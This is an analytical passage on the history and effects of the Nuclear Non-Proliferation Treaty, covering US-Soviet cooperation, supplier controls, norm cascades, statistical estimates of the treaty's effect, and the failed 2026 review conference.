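Some governments considered building the bomb mainly because a neighbour might get one. Such a government could gain from promising to abstain if the neighbour made the same promise and inspectors checked it. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that his country could develop nuclear weapons "rather quickly and quite easily". He said Sweden had no desire to do so, but that this would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. He hoped an agreement among the great powers would spare his government the decision. Erlander said this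 five years before the treaty existed, so he wasn't inventing a reason afterwards. But his party was divided over the bomb, and Sweden might have decided against building one anyway.

Verdier's Egyptian example is weaker. He says that Egypt would have pursued the bomb if not for American diplomacy, which included reassurances that Israel would not "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. By most accounts Israel had a usable device by 1967, so Egypt had good reason to doubt those reassurances.

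States also need assurance that others are still complying after they sign. Kaplow (2014) argues that where states comply because others do, the regime's record with other countries should affect whether a state complies. He tested this on data about violations of the nonproliferation rules and found strong support. If he is right, an unpunished violation can weaken compliance even among states that have no quarrel with the violator.

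Neighbours can sometimes arrange nuclear restraint without a superpower. Brazil and Argentina were rivals with nuclear programmes, and both stayed out of the NPT for decades. According to the historian Tatiana Coutto, they restrained themselves through trust-building measures they designed together (reviewed in Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015, *Forum, No. 8*).

### Civilian technology and the grand bargain

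Diplomats usually describe the NPT as a grand bargain in which most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology, a promise of disarmament talks and restraint by their neighbours. Francis Gavin, a historian of American nuclear policy, and his colleagues discuss archival work, much of which casts doubt on this account. Dane Swango, for example, argues that the United States conceded little when it accepted Article IV, on peaceful nuclear energy. Washington had shared nuclear technology before the treaty, and afterwards it still chose its partners according to its broader interests. Gavin doubts that either superpower took its promises on technology and disarmament very seriously.

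Technology is also a poor incentive to join the NPT if countries can get it without joining. In June 1974 the United States announced agreements to supply reactors and fuel to Egypt and Israel, neither of which belonged to the treaty.

Suppliers became stricter after India's nuclear test in May 1974. According to *The Smiling Buddha effect*, an article on Canadian and American policy after the test, the two governments threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials from countries that had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Italy, Japan and South Korea all ratified within about two years. The clearest case is South Korea, which wanted American loans to build a reactor called Kori-2. In March 1975 a resolution in Congress called on the US Export-Import Bank to defer the loans. Canada, which was selling South Korea another reactor, also pressed it to ratify.

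According to the same article, the United States did not always promote its own treaty. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, had secretly been telling Japan that the United States did not want it to ratify, because he wanted to keep China unsure of Japan's nuclear intentions. He changed this advice after the Indian test. The West German and Dutch parliaments had approved ratification before the test, although some accounts also credit American pressure with bringing those countries in.

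So the threat of losing technology did more to win over these holdouts than the offer in Article IV. This is still a kind of bargain, though a less friendly one than diplomats describe at review conferences. The threat probably mattered less for the states that signed at once, since nobody had to threaten them.

### Security guarantees

A government that wants nuclear weapons because it fears attack may accept an ally's nuclear protection instead. Norway and Sweden, for example, were neighbours with similar fears of the Soviet Union. Norway belonged to NATO and could rely on American nuclear protection, while Sweden was neutral and kept a weapons programme until 1972. Verdier says that Norway excluded the nuclear option as soon as it joined the alliance. But he dates that decision to 1954, five years after Norway joined, so the connection is looser than he suggests.

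Verdier says that the East European states, with the possible exception of Romania, gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for Soviet protection. This overstates how much choice they had, since Moscow had troops in several of these countries and could have stopped them anyway. He also links the acceleration of nuclear programmes in North Korea, Iraq and Iran to the weakening of Soviet guarantees around 1990. This is plausible for North Korea, which had a defence treaty with Moscow, but much less so for Iran, which had never had comparable protection.

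The effect of a security guarantee is hard to separate from the effects of whatever comes with it. Hal Brands, a historian reviewing recent work on proliferation in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), asks how much of West German and South Korean restraint came from the promise of protection and how much from the American troops stationed there. When South Korea planned to buy a French reprocessing plant, the United States threatened to stop delivering fuel and equipment for an American reactor, but also promised to keep its forces in the country. South Korea gave up the plant, but this doesn't show whether the threat or the promise persuaded it.

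Guarantees also make it harder for a superpower to keep another part of the grand bargain, its promise to disarm. As Gavin points out, a superpower that promises to protect many allies with nuclear weapons needs more of those weapons.

### Coercion by both powers

In the summer of 1977 South Africa was preparing to test a nuclear device in the Kalahari Desert. A Soviet satellite passed over the site on 3 and 4 July, and Moscow told Washington about the preparations on 6 August. Sarah Bidgood, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes a sustained joint effort to prevent the test. Moscow probably endangered one of its spies in South Africa by sharing what it knew, and Washington accepted that putting pressure on South Africa might damage American diplomacy over Rhodesia and Namibia. Senior Soviet officials worked with the Americans in private even as the Soviet press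 accused the West of helping South Africa get the bomb.

South Africa did not carry out the test, but it later built nuclear weapons. The case is good evidence that the two powers could coerce a state by acting together, and weaker evidence that they could make it give up a programme it wanted.

The two powers also cooperated on less dramatic matters. According to Bidgood, the Soviet Union sided with the United States more often than France, West Germany and Japan did at the London meetings where exporting countries set rules for nuclear trade. American and Soviet officials met about nonproliferation every six months during much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Curbing Spread of A-Arms* reported that people gave this cooperation much of the credit for keeping the number of countries known to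 have exploded a nuclear device to six. At the start of John F. Kennedy's presidency, some had predicted 25 within 25 years.

### Why neither power would enforce the rule alone

Coe and Vaynman try to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They call this cooperation "superpower collusion" because the two countries reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of particular states, including their own allies.

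Their argument starts with the advantages that each superpower saw, until well into the 1960s, in letting its friends have the bomb. But if the United States armed its friends, the Soviet Union would arm its own, and neither bloc would end up far ahead. President Kennedy, for example, worried that Israel's reactor would lead Egypt to ask Moscow for nuclear help. Both superpowers would also lose influence, since allies with their own bombs have less need to listen to them. In a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), Andrew Coe therefore calls selective proliferation "negative-sum", meaning the two powers together lose more than they gain.

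However, neither power would want to prevent proliferation alone, because enforcement is expensive and a country under pressure from one superpower can turn to the other. After China's 1964 nuclear test, President Johnson set up a committee under Roswell Gilpatric. Coe reports that it reached a similar conclusion, recognising that the United States could prevent proliferation only if the Soviet Union cooperated.

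Some invented numbers make the argument easier to follow.

**Illustration 1: sharing the burden.** Suppose that each superpower gains 4 if one country's weapons programme is stopped, and that stopping it imposes a burden of 6. A superpower that acts alone also loses 1 in influence, because the target resents it and moves closer to the other superpower. Acting alone gives it 4 − 6 − 1 = −3, so it does nothing. If the two split the burden equally, neither loses influence and each gets 4 − 3 = +1. Neither gains by withholding its share, because the other will not carry on by itself.

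If each superpower has 12 units of effort available, and stopping a country together takes 3 units from each, they can stop four countries. If ten countries want the bomb, the other six will give it up only for some other reason, such as technology, protection or their neighbours' restraint.

Coe and Vaynman use this limit to combine two older views of the NPT. One view treats it as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else, the other as a grand bargain. In their theory, willing compliance leaves few enough holdouts for the superpowers to coerce, and many states comply only because they expect the superpowers to deal with those holdouts.

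The result depends on the values assumed. If stopping a programme were worth 8 to one superpower, it would gain 8 − 6 − 1 = +1 by acting alone and would not need a partner. The two powers also need not value success equally. Nye, in *The U.S. and Soviet Stakes in Nuclear Nonproliferation*, notes that a common interest is not necessarily an equal one, and that some analysts thought the Soviet Union had more at risk. If success were worth 6 to Moscow and 2 to Washington, they could still divide the burden 5 to 1 and each gain 1. They would first have to agree that this division was fair, and that agreement would be hard to negotiate.

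The loss of influence matters too, because it reflects the fear that the rival will benefit. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), which draws on three historical cases, finds that great powers are more likely to cooperate on nuclear matters when they don't think it matters if one side gains more than the other, when policymakers think long term, and when cheating is hard to hide. Bustamante's *Competition, Collusion, and Inclusion* (2024) argues that members of the nuclear club, and of the great-power club in general, may help an outsider join when they compete with each other and can keep it out when they collude.

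Coe and Vaynman's data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the NPT fit the theory. The superpowers pressed other states to accept the regime, colluded in responding to suspicious nuclear activity, and did not offer help or protection to states seeking the bomb. Coe later described the findings on the United States more strongly, saying that after the mid-1960s it opposed proliferation to every state, including some that never pursued weapons but looked interested or capable.

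The data are better evidence of what the superpowers did than of what their reactions achieved, since a state that gave in might not have built the bomb anyway. "Opposed" also covers a wide range of effort. It includes US policy towards the Israeli, South African and Pakistani programmes, which the United States tried and failed to stop before settling for asking each government not to test or announce its weapons.

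### Soviet parity, West Germany and American "inhibition"

Leopoldo Nuti, a Cold War historian who also took part in the Maddux and Macdonald forum, thinks Coe and Vaynman have the wrong cause. They trace collusion to the trouble that newly nuclear allies had caused, as France did for Washington and China for Moscow. Nuti puts more weight on strategic parity, meaning the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States as heavily as the United States could strike it. While America was fairly safe from attack, it could accept the risk of sharing nuclear arrangements with its European allies. Once it was vulnerable, those arrangements became much more dangerous, and both superpowers wanted to stabilise Europe. Nuti sees nonproliferation as partly a result of this change, not its cause.

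For the Soviet Union, he adds, the main concern was always Germany. He cites Balazs Szalontai's research on Soviet policy towards India, which quotes a Soviet diplomat at the UN saying that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, while a West German one could lead to a third world war. Moscow disliked India's criticism of the NPT in 1967 and 1968 because it might encourage similar criticism in Bonn. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974. By then West Germany's parliament had approved the treaty, and a nuclear India might help to balance China.

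Nuti's account explains the timing better because it fits the drafting history, in which the arguments over Articles I and II were mostly about West Germany. But he agrees that the superpowers colluded once they had settled Article I, and that there is plenty of evidence for it, so he mainly disputes Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why the collusion began. The Indian case does more to weaken their account of how it worked, because a superpower that excuses a useful country is acting on who its friends and enemies are as well as on a general rule.

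In a third explanation, the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that China's 1964 test convinced American officials that one new nuclear state would lead to many others. Coe replies that the change began earlier, since in 1961 the Kennedy administration was already discouraging allies from getting the bomb and had announced support for the Irish resolution. Coe also doubts that the knock-on effect was as large as Miller suggests, because the United States managed to stop most other states from getting the bomb even after India's test. The explanations are partly compatible, since American officials could have worried about France in 1961, China in 1964 and Soviet missiles throughout.

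Gavin gives the Soviet Union a smaller part, treating cooperation with Moscow as one tool among many. He argues that since 1945 the United States has followed "strategies of inhibition", policies to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons to both enemies and friends. He ranks this aim alongside containing the Soviet bloc and promoting liberal capitalism as one of the main purposes of American foreign policy. The strategies included legal agreements, coercion, assurance, alliances and even the pursuit of nuclear superiority.

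This account is too broad, because nearly any policy fits it. Julia Macdonald asks what would fall outside the list, since it covers civilian nuclear aid, American weapons on allied soil, and even the plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, which had held up the NPT for years. Elisabeth Roehrlich points out that the Johnson administration claimed in its background papers that every American government since the Second World War had tried to prevent proliferation. The papers left out Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's offer of civilian nuclear technology, which many scholars think also helped to spread weapons.

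Even so, Gavin is probably right that much of the pressure on individual states came from the United States. Miller found that US sanctions worked when the threat was credible and the target depended heavily on the United States for trade, aid or troops. South Korea and Taiwan fit that description better than any country in the Soviet camp. In a review in H-Diplo/RJISSF's *Roundtable 15-35* (2024), Miller agrees with the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons that the United States remains at the centre of the regime, though he thinks she underplays American coercion. Bell et al. (2023) also attribute the regime's success to US power and domestic political consensus, and warn that as these decline Washington will have to "pay more" for nonproliferation deals.

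In such cases, the Soviet Union contributed mostly by refusing to help, which is easy to overlook because a refusal leaves little evidence. Its refusal mattered most for countries such as Egypt that might really have turned to Moscow.

### Norm emergence, cascade and internalisation

In the mechanisms so far, a government knows what it wants and responds to incentives. Finnemore and Sikkink allow for changes in what governments want, or in what they think a respectable state should do. Their theory divides the life of a norm into three stages.

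In the first stage, emergence, people called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments to adopt a new standard. Frank Aiken, who put forward a series of Irish resolutions at the UN, fits this description well. The superpowers were persuaded later because, as Gibbons (2021) notes, they took longer to work out how dangerous widespread proliferation might be.

If enough governments accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point and starts a cascade, in which more governments join partly because others have. They want to look legitimate, to conform or to think well of themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have accepted a norm. Which states have accepted it also matters, because some are critical to achieving the norm's purpose.

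In the last stage, internalisation, governments take the norm for granted. Officials stop debating whether to obey it, and laws, ministries and professional training keep it going.

Persuasion is difficult to document, because a government that gave up the bomb on principle looks much like one that never wanted it. But some evidence comes from the US Defense Department, which had little reason to exaggerate the power of norms. Knox and Squassoni (2021) report that a 1963 study by the department gave moral pressures and the hope that nuclear weapons would not spread as two of the reasons for countries not to acquire them.

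Ukraine is a later example. In July 1990, more than a year before independence, its parliament declared that Ukraine would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. Nobody had yet offered it money. The memory of Chernobyl and the wish to get away from Moscow probably influenced the declaration as much as the NPT did. After independence, with Soviet missiles still on its territory, Ukraine became less willing to give up nuclear weapons and held out for compensation and security assurances before joining the treaty in 1994. Verdier credits American mediation and financial help for the outcome. The norm may have shaped Ukraine's opening position, but Ukraine gave up the missiles only as part of a bargain.

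The second stage also fits the NPT, but awkwardly. Around half the members of the United Nations signed on the first day, so by numbers alone the treaty was already past the tipping point. But other governments cared more about whether West Germany, Italy and Japan would sign than about another dozen signatures from countries with no reactors.

Illustration 2 shows how a cascade of states joining a rule can stall. Two founders agree on the rule, and each of eight other states will join once enough states are already members. The least reluctant needs 2 members, the next needs 3, and so on up to 9.

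| | Members each of the eight states needs to see | Final membership |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| One state becomes slightly more reluctant | 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4 |
| An inducement lowers one 5 to 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |

In the original case, the first state joins because the founders have, which makes three members. That is enough for the second state, which makes four, and the rest join in turn until all ten belong. If the state that needed four members now needs five, membership stops at four, because every remaining state needs at least five. An inducement to one of the two states that need five would bring in all six remaining states, because once that state joins, the other follows, and then the last four do too.

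The first two groups of states have nearly the same attitudes, yet one group's rule becomes universal and the other's fails. Someone who saw only the final membership could give the founders too much credit, or blame them for a failure that one reluctant government caused. This may also explain why a superpower would spend so much effort on a single country. It could account for American and Canadian pressure on Italy and Japan in 1974–76, though Italy and Japan were also important enough to press for their own sake.

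The illustration leaves out that governments consider which states have joined as well as how many. Erlander was concerned about West Germany, and a hundred other countries' signatures could not have reassured him without West Germany's.

### Which mechanisms needed two powers

Of the five mechanisms, only joint coercion needed both superpowers by its own logic, and the number was two only because of the circumstances of the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman's argument requires every power able to shelter a target to take part, which in the 1960s mostly meant the United States and the Soviet Union. After the Soviet collapse, a country under American pressure had fewer powers to turn to for protection, and the United States could do more alone, although Macdonald notes that this is increasingly costly for one superpower.

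A security guarantee needs one strong, credible protector. Having two protectors was useful in Europe because each bloc had countries that might have wanted the bomb, but Norway did not need a Soviet promise. Withholding technology works if all the important suppliers join in. According to Verdier, the United States and the Soviet Union had an effective monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977, so for a while their agreement was nearly enough. But Canada, France and West Germany also offered reactors and reprocessing plants, so the superpowers had to get them to join.

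Assurance has to come from a state's own rivals, and Brazil and Argentina gave it to each other. The superpowers mattered to Sweden because they could restrain West Germany. Ireland showed that persuasion does not require a great power. A cascade needs either enough early members or the right ones, and in the second illustration any two states would have started the same process.

Having more than two powers would reduce each one's share of the burden of collusion but make collusion harder to arrange. In the first illustration, three powers sharing the burden would each contribute 2 and gain 2, but any one of them could ruin the effort by helping the target. China had this option. It stayed out of the NPT until 1992, and by most accounts it gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in the early 1980s.

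## How far the rule spread, and who refused it

China and several other important countries joined the NPT a generation late. The four states that voted against the treaty in 1968 all joined later, with Cuba last in 2002. Brazil and France, which had abstained, also joined, but India never has.

The treaty had about 140 members in 1990 and nearly 180 by the spring of 1995. About twenty of the new members were successors to the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, so part of the increase came from the breakup of those countries. *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) puts the current membership at 190. Some lists give 191 because they still count North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The only UN members outside the treaty are India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan, which became independent in 2011.

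### Slow ratifications and late arrivals

A government signs the treaty to show that it intends to join, but becomes a member only by ratifying or acceding. Some of the countries that the superpowers most wanted to bind took a long time to ratify after signing, and others did not sign in the early years.

| Country | Signed | Became a member |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 1969 | May 1975 |
| West Germany | November 1969 | May 1975 |
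| Japan | February 1970 | June 1976 |
| South Africa | Did not sign | July 1991 |
| China | Did not sign | March 1992 |
| France | Did not sign | August 1992 |
| Argentina | Did not sign | February 1995 |
| Brazil | Did not sign | September 1998 |

West Germany signed the treaty only after Willy Brandt replaced Kiesinger as chancellor. Kiesinger's finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, had compared it to the peace of Versailles. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands then had to wait to ratify until Euratom and the IAEA agreed in April 1973 on how to share inspections. The five ratified together on 2 May 1975. Japan held out for inspection terms as good as Euratom's. The ban that the superpowers had settled in 1966 was not enough to bring in these allies. They also wanted acceptable inspection terms under Article III, and after India's test their suppliers put pressure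 on them.

The five late arrivals joined for different reasons. South Africa joined after dismantling six bombs, as apartheid was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola. Argentina and Brazil had set up a joint inspection agency in 1991, before they joined. France announced in June 1991 that it would join, and China did the same two months later. Staying out would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty, at a time when it was trying to repair its reputation after the Tiananmen killings. Its accession therefore looks something like the later part of a norm cascade.

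Joint US–Soviet pressure doesn't explain these accessions well, because the Soviet Union was collapsing or gone by then. At most, that pressure explains why there was a treaty for these countries to join. North Korea is a better example of superpower influence, though a discouraging one. Moscow persuaded it to join in 1985 by promising power reactors, but North Korea later used a reactor of its own to produce plutonium for weapons.

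In 1995 the members had to decide whether to keep the treaty, because its first 25-year term was ending. More than a hundred governments sponsored a Canadian proposal to extend it indefinitely, and the conference adopted the extension without a vote on 11 May. To win the extension, the United States and its partners accepted a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The United States did most of the lobbying, so the most important decision about the treaty since 1968 needed American leadership, at a time when there was no second superpower to share it.

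### India's test and the suppliers' club

The plutonium in India's 1974 device came from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and argued that a peaceful nuclear explosion was allowed. The NPT did not bind India, which had not signed it. Some exporters that belonged to the treaty had been meeting since 1971 as the Zangger Committee, which listed the goods that should trigger safeguards. France was outside the treaty and did not take part.

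American officials sounded out the Soviet Union about common export rules in the second half of 1974. They also needed France, which agreed to attend only if the talks were confidential. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, France, West Germany and Japan met in London in April 1975. Two months later, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology along with reactors, so export rules that excluded West Germany would have left a large gap.

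The seven accepted guidelines by early 1976. A buyer had to promise not to use imports for any nuclear explosive, which removed India's excuse. It also had to accept safeguards on the imports, protect them physically and get the supplier's consent before passing on sensitive items. Suppliers promised restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Eight more countries soon joined, five from Western Europe and three from the Soviet bloc, and the IAEA published the guidelines in 1978. The participating countries became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

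The suppliers negotiated the group's core rules together. Washington consulted Moscow early, but the two did not settle those rules before bringing in the others. Both were willing to go further and sell only to countries that put all their nuclear plants under safeguards, but France and West Germany refused. The suppliers adopted that condition only in 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq, an NPT member, had hidden a weapons programme. The two superpowers could not secure the rule they preferred by agreeing between themselves, because other countries controlled some of the goods it was supposed to cover.

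Because the group was a club of suppliers, buyers had no part in writing its guidelines. Many developing countries saw the guidelines as a retreat from the NPT's promise to share civilian technology. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India, letting it buy nuclear goods without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. Treaty members that had forgone the bomb partly for access to technology could reasonably question what they had gained by doing so.

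### Fewer bombs than people expected

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today: the five recognised by the NPT, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* credits the NPT and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. *Durable institution under fire?*, a study of how the treaty might fare with several great powers, notes that more than 30 states have explored acquiring nuclear weapons.

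Comparing actual proliferation with old forecasts probably overstates the treaty's effect. Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts to prevent proliferation failed, and officials who warned of it often counted countries that could build a bomb, many of which did not want one. Proliferation did slow after 1968. Six states had the bomb by the end of 1967, if Israel is included, and only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea built one later. But three of those four had not joined the treaty when they built theirs. This is equally consistent with the treaty restraining its members and with countries that planned to build a bomb staying out.

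This second possibility, called selection, is the main obstacle to measuring what the NPT did. States choose whether to join, and those that never wanted nuclear weapons can join without giving up anything they wanted. Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be.

**Illustration 3: a treaty with no effect.** Suppose that 20 of 100 states want the bomb, and that half of those 20 will start a weapons programme whether or not they join a treaty. All 80 states that don't want the bomb join, and so do 10 of the 20 that want it. Five of those 10 members start a programme. A researcher might compare members with non-members in three ways.

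| States compared | Members that start a programme | Non-members that start a programme |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 5 of 90 (6%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| The 20 that want the bomb, plus 10 that only look as if they might | 5 of 20 (25%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Only the 20 that want the bomb | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

The first comparison makes a useless treaty look very effective. The second is closer to what a careful researcher can do, because researchers can observe wealth, industry and hostile neighbours but not intentions. It still makes the treaty appear to halve the risk. Only the third correctly shows that the treaty has no effect, and it requires knowing what governments secretly want.

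The most prominent attempt by political scientists to deal with this is a 2016 article by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies reviews in *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Fuhrmann and Lupu first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty. They then matched pairs of "country-years" (one country in one year) that looked alike in the data except that one country was a member and the other was not. In the matched data, the estimated annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

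That is a large difference, about a sixth of the risk. The 6.65% figure describes one country in one year, so it doesn't mean that 6.65% of countries would have sought the bomb without the treaty. Of 13 earlier quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu listed, only six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation. The other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Jones modelled how states start, complete and abandon weapons programmes, and also found that the nonproliferation regime discourages states without a programme from pursuing one.

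CSIS considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that the question can be settled. Governments that want the bomb have good reasons to hide it, so the matching may miss this motive. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks suggest that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. There are also few cases, and historians disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, so recoding a handful of events can change a finding.

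American sanctions might be one such factor. Reviewers in the forum by Saunders and colleagues credit Nicholas Miller with explaining why the effect of sanctions is hard to see, since a leader who expects to be punished may never start a programme. If the countries that joined the NPT were also those most exposed to American punishment, the threat of sanctions could account for some of the restraint that the matched comparison attributes to the treaty. The comparison could also understate the treaty's effect. If the treaty kept a country's neighbours from arming, that country had less reason to arm even if it stayed outside, and comparing members with non-members would miss this benefit.

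Kaplow (2015) found that a state's pattern of membership in nuclear agreements affects how likely other countries are to make sacrifices to stop it if it seeks the bomb, because the pattern is evidence of what the state wants. A treaty that only sorted states by their intentions, without changing them, could therefore still help enforcers decide where to apply pressure.

The treaty has constrained some countries. CSIS describes governments that inherit it from predecessors with different aims, then find it hard to leave because expelling inspectors would reveal their plans. Iran is roughly such a case, since the Shah's government ratified the treaty in 1970 and the Islamic Republic inherited it. But inspectors did not stop Iraq from running a secret programme in the 1980s. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* claims that no country has produced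 nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This may be slightly too generous, because American intelligence in the 1990s thought that North Korea, then still a member, might already have one or two bombs.

The treaty probably did reduce proliferation, but by less than the old forecasts suggest, and nobody can state the amount with much confidence. This supports only half of the causal claim. Fuhrmann and Lupu compare members with non-members, but every member joined a treaty that the superpowers had drafted. No second group of countries joined an NPT written by, say, the eight nonaligned states in Geneva, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the bilateral start mattered.

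Kaplow's 2022 book *Signing Away the Bomb* offers some evidence on why membership grew. It extends his argument about compliance to the decision to join, using Australia and Switzerland as examples. He also disputes a common view that demanding agreements attract fewer members, arguing that a regime that looks effective can be more attractive to join. On this account, the superpowers helped by making the rule believable, and any group of countries able to do that could have helped in the same way.

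### The charge of discrimination

India objected that the treaty made countries without nuclear weapons give up the option of building them, but didn't make the nuclear powers accept limits at the same time. The draft its diplomats had circulated in 1966 called for both. The cut-off date made matters worse by letting China join as a nuclear-weapon state, while India, which had lost a war to China in 1962, could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Indian officials asked the nuclear powers for security guarantees in 1967 but did not get what they wanted.

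India's principles are hard to separate from its interests. In 1988 Rajiv Gandhi proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by 2010, a plan that is hard to dismiss as a mere excuse for building them. Ten years later India tested weapons openly, and Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, condemned "nuclear apartheid". India then spent years seeking admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which it had long criticised. It seems to have objected both to the division of states into two classes and to being put in the less privileged one.

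China and France had less reason to complain about their own treatment, since the treaty would have recognised their arsenals. Beijing denounced it anyway as a US–Soviet plot to keep a nuclear monopoly. China was on bad terms with both superpowers, and in 1969 its troops fought Soviet forces on their border. France said the real problem was disarmament and promised to behave as though it had signed. It broke that promise, at least in spirit, when it agreed in the 1970s to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, though it dropped both deals under American pressure. The treaty's bilateral origin probably made it easier for both governments to refuse, because they could reject it as someone else's arrangement.

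Article VI was meant to make the inequality temporary. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. Critics say the nuclear powers have treated the promise as optional. *A Broken Bargain?*, from the London-based think tank BASIC, describes how governments increasingly read the treaty's obligations as separate, even though non-nuclear states accepted them as a package.

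Frustration over Article VI led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession for everyone. The negotiation was broad-first, and the nuclear-armed states boycotted it. A UN conference adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining, and it came into force in January 2021. Ireland, which had started the campaign for a nonproliferation treaty in 1958, was among the new treaty's leading supporters. More than 70 countries have joined, but none has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO.

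The ban treaty applies the same rule to every state, but no state that would have to give up nuclear weapons has accepted it. The NPT gained the support of states with nuclear weapons by letting them keep those weapons, which made its rule unequal. A broad forum can produce a fairer rule, but it cannot make the states whose behaviour matters most agree to it.

Defenders of the NPT reply that the inequality it recorded already existed. Without the treaty, the five powers would still have had their bombs, and everyone else's neighbours would have been freer to build them. The treaty also gave non-nuclear states a legal promise of disarmament. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2025 it had 12,241, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figure quoted in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*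 (2026). NTI warns that the treaty would be extraordinarily hard to rebuild because the political conditions that made it possible are gone.

The argument about neighbours is the best of these, because it gives a country a reason to stay in the NPT even if the nuclear powers never disarm. The argument from falling arsenals is weaker. Most of the reduction came from the end of the Cold War and from US–Soviet and US–Russian agreements, and it is hard to show that Article VI caused much of it. Resentment over slow disarmament has done less damage to nonproliferation than critics might expect. Austria, Ireland and Mexico campaigned for the ban treaty and have shown no interest in building a bomb. Only North Korea has left the NPT, and it did not leave over slow disarmament.

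### The treaty in 2026

The latest NPT review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks on a text that had shrunk to eight pages. The final draft said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected this sentence and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The United States insisted on keeping a criticism of Iran. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the document forward.

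The 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to fail. In 2015, the United States blocked a proposal for a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. That zone was part of the deal that extended the treaty in 1995. In 2022, Russia objected to wording about a Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) reports that the last agreed final document dates from 2010. Conferences also failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005, but three had never failed in a row before. The treaty's obligations continue without a final document.

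The deletions from the draft are more worrying than the missing document. Geo News reports that negotiators dropped a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", all concern about North Korea's programme, and a direct call for Russia and the United States to negotiate new limits on their arsenals. Sethi and Samudra (2026) found that a passage on nuclear sharing, the issue that had delayed the original treaty, was reduced to a vague acknowledgement in the third revision and removed in the fourth. Less than two months before the conference, France had announced nuclear cooperation with eight European partners. Observers from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will complained that the draft read as if nuclear-armed states had written it, according to InDepthNews.

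Cooperation among the great powers had also weakened. Russia pushed to delete the text on North Korea, over South Korean objections, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). When Viet asked for agreement at least on improving the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well. A country under American pressure can now hope that Russia or China will protect it, which superpower collusion was supposed to prevent. *Durable institution under fire?* had warned that competition among several great powers would make enforcement and reform harder, though it also said smaller states might gain more influence.

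New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Ballawar (2026), in *Slow Drift Towards Catastrophe*, writes that those arsenals have no binding limits for the first time since the early 1970s. That is not quite right legally, because the first limits lapsed in 1977 and the United States never ratified the treaty meant to replace them, although both sides largely observed the limits until 1986. With no such understanding in place now and China expanding its arsenal, defenders of the NPT can no longer point to steady reductions.

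Iran is the more immediate test. The IAEA's board has found it in breach of its safeguards agreement, two nuclear-armed states have attacked its inspected facilities, and members of its parliament are debating withdrawal from the treaty. Iranian hardliners can argue that membership did not protect the country, while Iran's opponents can argue that only force kept it from using the treaty as cover for a weapons program. If Iran leaves and builds a weapon, others may follow. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would do so quickly.

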